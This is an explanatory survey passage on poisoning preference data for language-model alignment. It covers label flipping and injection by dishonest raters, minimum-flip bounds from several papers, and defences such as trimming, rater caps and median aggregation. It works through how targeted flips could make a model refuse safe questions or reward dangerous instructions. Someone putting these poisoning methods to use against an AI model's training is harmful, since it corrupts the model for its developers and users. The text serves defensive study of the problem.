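Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 set a safe explanation about cleaning products against a refusal. Of those 100 labels, 90 favour the explanation. If 80 labels in the whole dataset flip at random, on average fewer than one of them is among the 100, and the reward gap slips from 2.20 to 2.13. If the falsifier reverses 80 of the labels that favoured the explanation, only 10 still do, and the gap becomes −2.20. With the same KL penalty as in the earlier example, the policy goes from refusing about 1% of the time to about 99%. (This assumes that the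 reward model can score the topic separately from everything else.)

Only 0.8% of the labels are false in either case. A random sample of 100 labels has a 45% chance of containing none of them.

Researchers study two kinds of falsification. In *label flipping*, the attacker reverses the recorded preference on existing comparisons but can't change anything else. In *data injection*, the attacker adds new comparisons, with prompts and responses they choose. A dishonest rater can flip labels, but injection requires a way to get new material into the dataset.

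### Punishing harmless behaviour or rewarding harm

A deliberately falsified label, like a mistaken one, penalises the better response, and the damage depends on the two responses. If the label ranks a refusal above a safe explanation, the model learns to refuse needlessly. If it ranks dangerous instructions above a refusal, training penalises the model for refusing correctly and rewards it for giving the dangerous instructions.

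In the experiments below, one attack made answers longer, and the others moved a policy towards a target that the researchers had defined mathematically. The results show how many false labels those changes took. None of the experiments tried to make a model refuse safe questions or answer dangerous ones, which could take quite a different number.

### How much injected data an attacker needs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse the injection of new comparisons by a very capable attacker, who knows the existing data, the reference policy and the training method, and can write a pair of responses that differ in any way the model's features can represent. The attacker aims to bring the trained policy within a small distance of a target policy, using as few new comparisons as possible.

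For DPO, they assume a *log-linear* policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the weights of the target policy and $\theta_\mu$ those of the reference policy. Let $\bar n$ be the number of existing comparisons, $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from $\theta_\mu$, and $\epsilon'$ the attacker's tolerance. The attacker then needs at least

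$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

new comparisons, where $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.278. If $\lambda$ is 1, the target is 10 units from the reference and the tolerance is negligible, that comes to 360 comparisons when there are no existing data.

Because of the last term, the bound in this example falls to zero or below when the dataset contains 360 or more honest comparisons, and a developer can then conclude nothing from it. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that real targets often lie far from the reference policy.

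Yang and colleagues' paper on attacks cites this work as showing that an attacker must add a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset. But the proportional growth appears only in the upper bounds, which give a number of comparisons that is enough. An attacker might manage with far fewer, and needs none if the honest data already lead to the target.

Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists distant targets better than training with a separate reward model does. Their comparison divides a lower bound for DPO by an upper bound for the other method, so it is suggestive at best. Much of the difference may come from the penalty. With log-linear policies and the same features, both methods fit the same loss to the labels, but DPO penalises the policy's weights instead of the reward's. A penalty of $\lambda$ on the policy's weights is equivalent to a penalty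 of $\lambda/\beta^2$ on the reward's weights, which is 100 times as strong when $\beta$ is 0.1. A developer could presumably get the same resistance by penalising the reward model more heavily.

### The minimum number of flips

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study how few preference labels a rater would have to reverse to produce a given reward model. They assume the rater can see the labelled dataset but cannot alter prompts or responses.

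Their main finding is that attacks often use more flips than necessary. A reward model with a few thousand features cannot register every detail of 100,000 labels, so many different patterns of labels produce the same model, and some of them require fewer flips than others. Kusaka and colleagues derive a lower bound on the cheapest. Write the attacker's intended changes as a list with one number per comparison, and let $u$ be the part of that list that affects the reward model. The total change must then be at least

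$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{\max_i |u_i|}.$$

The proof treats each label as a probability that the attacker can adjust smoothly, and assumes that training keeps the features fixed and finds the exact optimum. Adding features makes the attack harder or leaves its difficulty unchanged. If training also changes the features, the attack could be much easier in the worst case, though Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic to describe real training.

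They then tested the idea on language models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, trained with DPO. They started with an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, they could cut the number of flips by 8% to 13%, and the answers still lengthened about as much as before or more. On the 160,800 comparisons of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they could cut it by 20% to 30%, but the answers lengthened less. Answers from the smallest model grew by 27% instead of 55%, and those from the largest by 127% instead of 163%. On a dataset with fewer comparisons than the models had features, they could not reduce the number of flips.

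The reductions in the number of false labels needed are modest, and on the largest dataset they had a drawback. The original attack is more worrying because reversing one label in twenty more than doubled the average length of one model's answers. It still required about 8,000 false labels on the largest dataset, or roughly 5,600 after the largest reduction, which is a lot of work for one rater.

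### When a few flips are enough

Yang and colleagues' attack paper makes the limits easier to interpret. It builds on the result, mentioned earlier, that flipping a label in log-linear DPO shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector. At the attacker's target policy, the honest labels pull training away with some gradient $g^\dagger$, and the shifts from the false labels have to cancel that pull. No single flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$, so an attack that leaves a remainder of at most $\varepsilon$ needs at least

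$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

flips. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the pull has a length of 20, an exact attack takes at least 100.

They also give conditions under which no attack with $K$ flips can work, however cleverly someone chooses them. One of these is

$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big),$$

where $B$ is the length of the largest shift and $\mu$ measures how closely the two most similar shifts are aligned, from 0 to 1. Suppose $B$ is 1 and the attacker can make 100 flips. If no two shifts are aligned at all, a pull longer than 10 rules out an exact attack. If $\mu$ is 0.2, the pull has to be longer than about 46, and if it is 1, longer than 100. A dataset full of near-identical comparisons is therefore easier to attack, because their shifts add up instead of partly cancelling.

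A developer would find this certificate hard to use. It applies to one target policy at a time, and $g^\dagger$ has to come from the honest labels, which a developer who suspects falsification does not have. Failing the test does not mean that an attack exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in general.

The experiments on real comparisons were small, with 7 flipped labels among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401. Yang and colleagues first chose which labels to flip, used the effect of those flips to define the target, and then tested whether their methods could recover the set. In the smaller test, the methods recovered all seven flips, and the resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained one as from the target. This confirms the mathematics, but the researchers had guaranteed that a solution existed, and an attacker who chooses their own target would not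 have that guarantee.

### Training that tolerates a bounded number of flips

In a later paper, Yang and colleagues turn the same result into a defence. The developer assumes that at most $K$ of the $N$ labels are false. For each comparison, they calculate

$$s_i=\beta\,\|\psi(x_i,y_i)-\psi(x_i,y'_i)\|,$$

where $\psi$ gives the features of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the other response. This is the size of the shift that a flip would cause, and it is the same whichever response the label favours. *Trimming* removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest:

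$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on comparison $i$. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight. Either version can add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The guarantee covers every possible set of up to $K$ flips. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest and $\delta$ for the highest score that survives trimming, the training gradient differs from the gradient on the full honest data by at most

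$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The left-hand fraction measures the damage from discarding comparisons, and the right-hand one measures the damage from flipped labels that remain. Yang and colleagues then derive from this a limit on how far the final policy can drift, however long training runs. The proof requires a log-linear policy whose weights stay within a bounded region, and a $K$ at least as large as the true number of flips.

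The guarantee is less impressive than it looks, because the same reasoning shows that $K$ flips shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the bound above. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and up to 500 flips, and that the top 500 comparisons score 1 each and the others no more than 0.2. The limit is then 0.05 without the defence and about 0.07 with it. Trimming may do much better than its bound if the discarded comparisons carry much the same information as the rest, but checking that would require the honest labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not rank the methods, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

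In the main experiment, the researchers trained log-linear policies on 160,000 Reddit comparisons and flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a stress test. The table shows the KL divergence between the policy trained on honest data and the policy from each method, so lower is better. WDPO and KLDPO are existing methods for cases where preferences shift between groups or over time.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
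|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Robust DPO, the corrected loss for random mistakes, is the best method in the first column and the worst in the last. Under targeted flips, it left the policy almost four times as far from the honest one as ordinary DPO did, even when given the true flip rate. As with concentrated mistakes, it strengthens the wrong preference wherever false labels outnumber honest ones. Dr. DPO fails for a related reason. It gives less weight to labels that are unlikely under the model, so it discounts the honest labels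 once the false ones have shaped the model.

Trimming does very well in the middle column, but there the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that trimming removes. The targeted attack pushed the policy in the opposite direction from honest training, and trimming removed only 42% of the comparisons it flipped. Against this attack, trimming alone did worse than no defence. Trimming combined with the penalty did much better, but the penalty by itself accounts for about 93% of the improvement over ordinary DPO.

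The defence also distorts the policy when the data is clean. When no labels were false but the developer still assumed 30%, trimming moved the policy by 0.018 and soft trimming by 0.007. The penalty moved it further, by 0.069 even without trimming. WDPO and KLDPO beat the new methods on targeted flips, but with no false labels they were still 0.096 and 0.089 away from the honest policy. An attack changes their results very little because they depart from the honest policy even without one.

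The penalty's drawbacks matter most when the attack is small. In tests on three datasets, with 6,000 training comparisons each, trimming with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% or 30% of labels were targeted flips. At 5%, the rate in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments, it left the policy at least twice as far from the honest policy as ordinary DPO did. A developer who expects a few dishonest raters would therefore do better without this defence, unless the attack is much more efficient than the one tested.

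Choosing $K$ is also difficult. When the true rate was 20%, Yang and colleagues picked $K$ by comparing each result with the honestly trained policy, which a real developer would not have. Even so, only 15 of the 36 chosen values were large enough for the guarantee to apply. The guarantee also covers only log-linear policies. They tried one nonlinear policy, with eight hidden units, and trimming with the penalty did 19% better on it than the penalty alone.

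The defence works no worse when false labels look like an honest minority opinion, because the score ignores which response a label favours and so never removes a label for disagreeing with the majority. But when the two responses are very different, as a detailed explanation and a refusal may well be, the defence removes everyone's labels, including those of people who honestly hold a minority view.

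### Limits on one rater's influence

A developer can also limit how many labels any one person contributes. In the example about cleaning products, two raters could have supplied all 80 false labels. If each person could label at most two comparisons on the same topic, the attack would take 40 raters. Kusaka and colleagues present their bounds partly as a way to judge the risk of letting untrusted people label a given number of comparisons. In their larger dataset, with a cap of 100 labels per person, the original 5% attack would need at least 81 dishonest raters, and the version needing the fewest false labels would take about 56.

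The limit can apply to a rater's effect instead of the number of labels. Suppose the training program averages the gradient from each rater's labels, shortens it if it is longer than $C$, and then averages over all $R$ raters. If $m$ of them are dishonest, they can shift the result by at most

$$\frac{2mC}{R},$$

since the most each can do is replace an honest vector of length $C$ with its opposite. With 2% of raters dishonest, that is $0.04C$. This holds whichever labels they falsify, and the developer doesn't have to guess $K$, although the final damage still depends on the number of dishonest raters.

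Limiting each rater's influence works equally well when false labels imitate a minority view, and it still gives a real minority influence in proportion to its share of the raters. But it also reduces the influence of specialists. If three toxicologists supply most of the correct labels about poisons, the limit gives more weight to people who know less.

### Checks of identity and history

A cap per rater achieves little if one person can open 40 accounts. Checking that each account belongs to a different person prevents this, and the check does not depend on the content of the labels. It is practical for paid raters under contract, but much harder for ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a public product, where a new account may be free.

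Checking a rater's history is less reliable. A developer can mix in comparisons with known answers and drop raters who get many wrong. This catches people who click at random, but someone who falsifies labels on only one topic can pass by answering everything else honestly. The developer could add test questions on that topic, but honest raters with unusual views would also fail any that ask for a preference.

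Suppose 10 of 100 raters honestly prefer refusals over explanations about chemicals, and two others choose refusals to steer the model. All 12 have the same record, so dropping them removes five honest raters for every dishonest one. Test questions about facts, such as whether a response names the right gas, are fairer to the minority, but they don't catch a falsifier who knows the facts and lies about their preference.

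Signs of coordination are better evidence, such as a group of new accounts all rating the same few prompts within an hour. Even these can mislead, because a patients' group might organise its members to rate medical answers, and the members might all give their honest opinions.

### Removing the reason to misreport

Developers might also try to make honesty the best strategy for raters. However, paying raters when they agree with each other rewards anyone with an unusual opinion for lying. A rater who prefers the refusal, and knows that 90% of the others prefer the explanation, earns the bonus 10% of the time by being honest and 90% of the time by lying. The scheme would therefore lead raters in the minority to falsify their labels.

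When raters give numerical scores, using the median instead of the average removes one reason to lie. Suppose five people rate how cautious a model should be, and their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average is 5. The person who answered 7 can raise it to 5.6 by claiming 10, but the median stays at 5 either way. If they answer below 5, the median moves further from what they want. As long as people care only about how close the result is to their own ideal, nobody gains by exaggerating. This works even when a false score looks like a sincere minority one, because making a score more extreme doesn't change the median. Minority raters still count, but they don't get more influence by holding their views more strongly.

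The argument for the median covers a single question and does not carry over to a reward model trained on thousands of connected pairwise comparisons. A label on one pair also changes the rewards of other responses with similar features, so a rater may gain by misreporting on a pair they don't care about to influence a pair they do care about.

Removing the gain from exaggeration also does not stop someone who sincerely wants the model to behave badly, because their honest answer is already harmful. Paying raters for accuracy may not stop them either, since a competitor or a political group may value the change in the model more than any payment from the developer.
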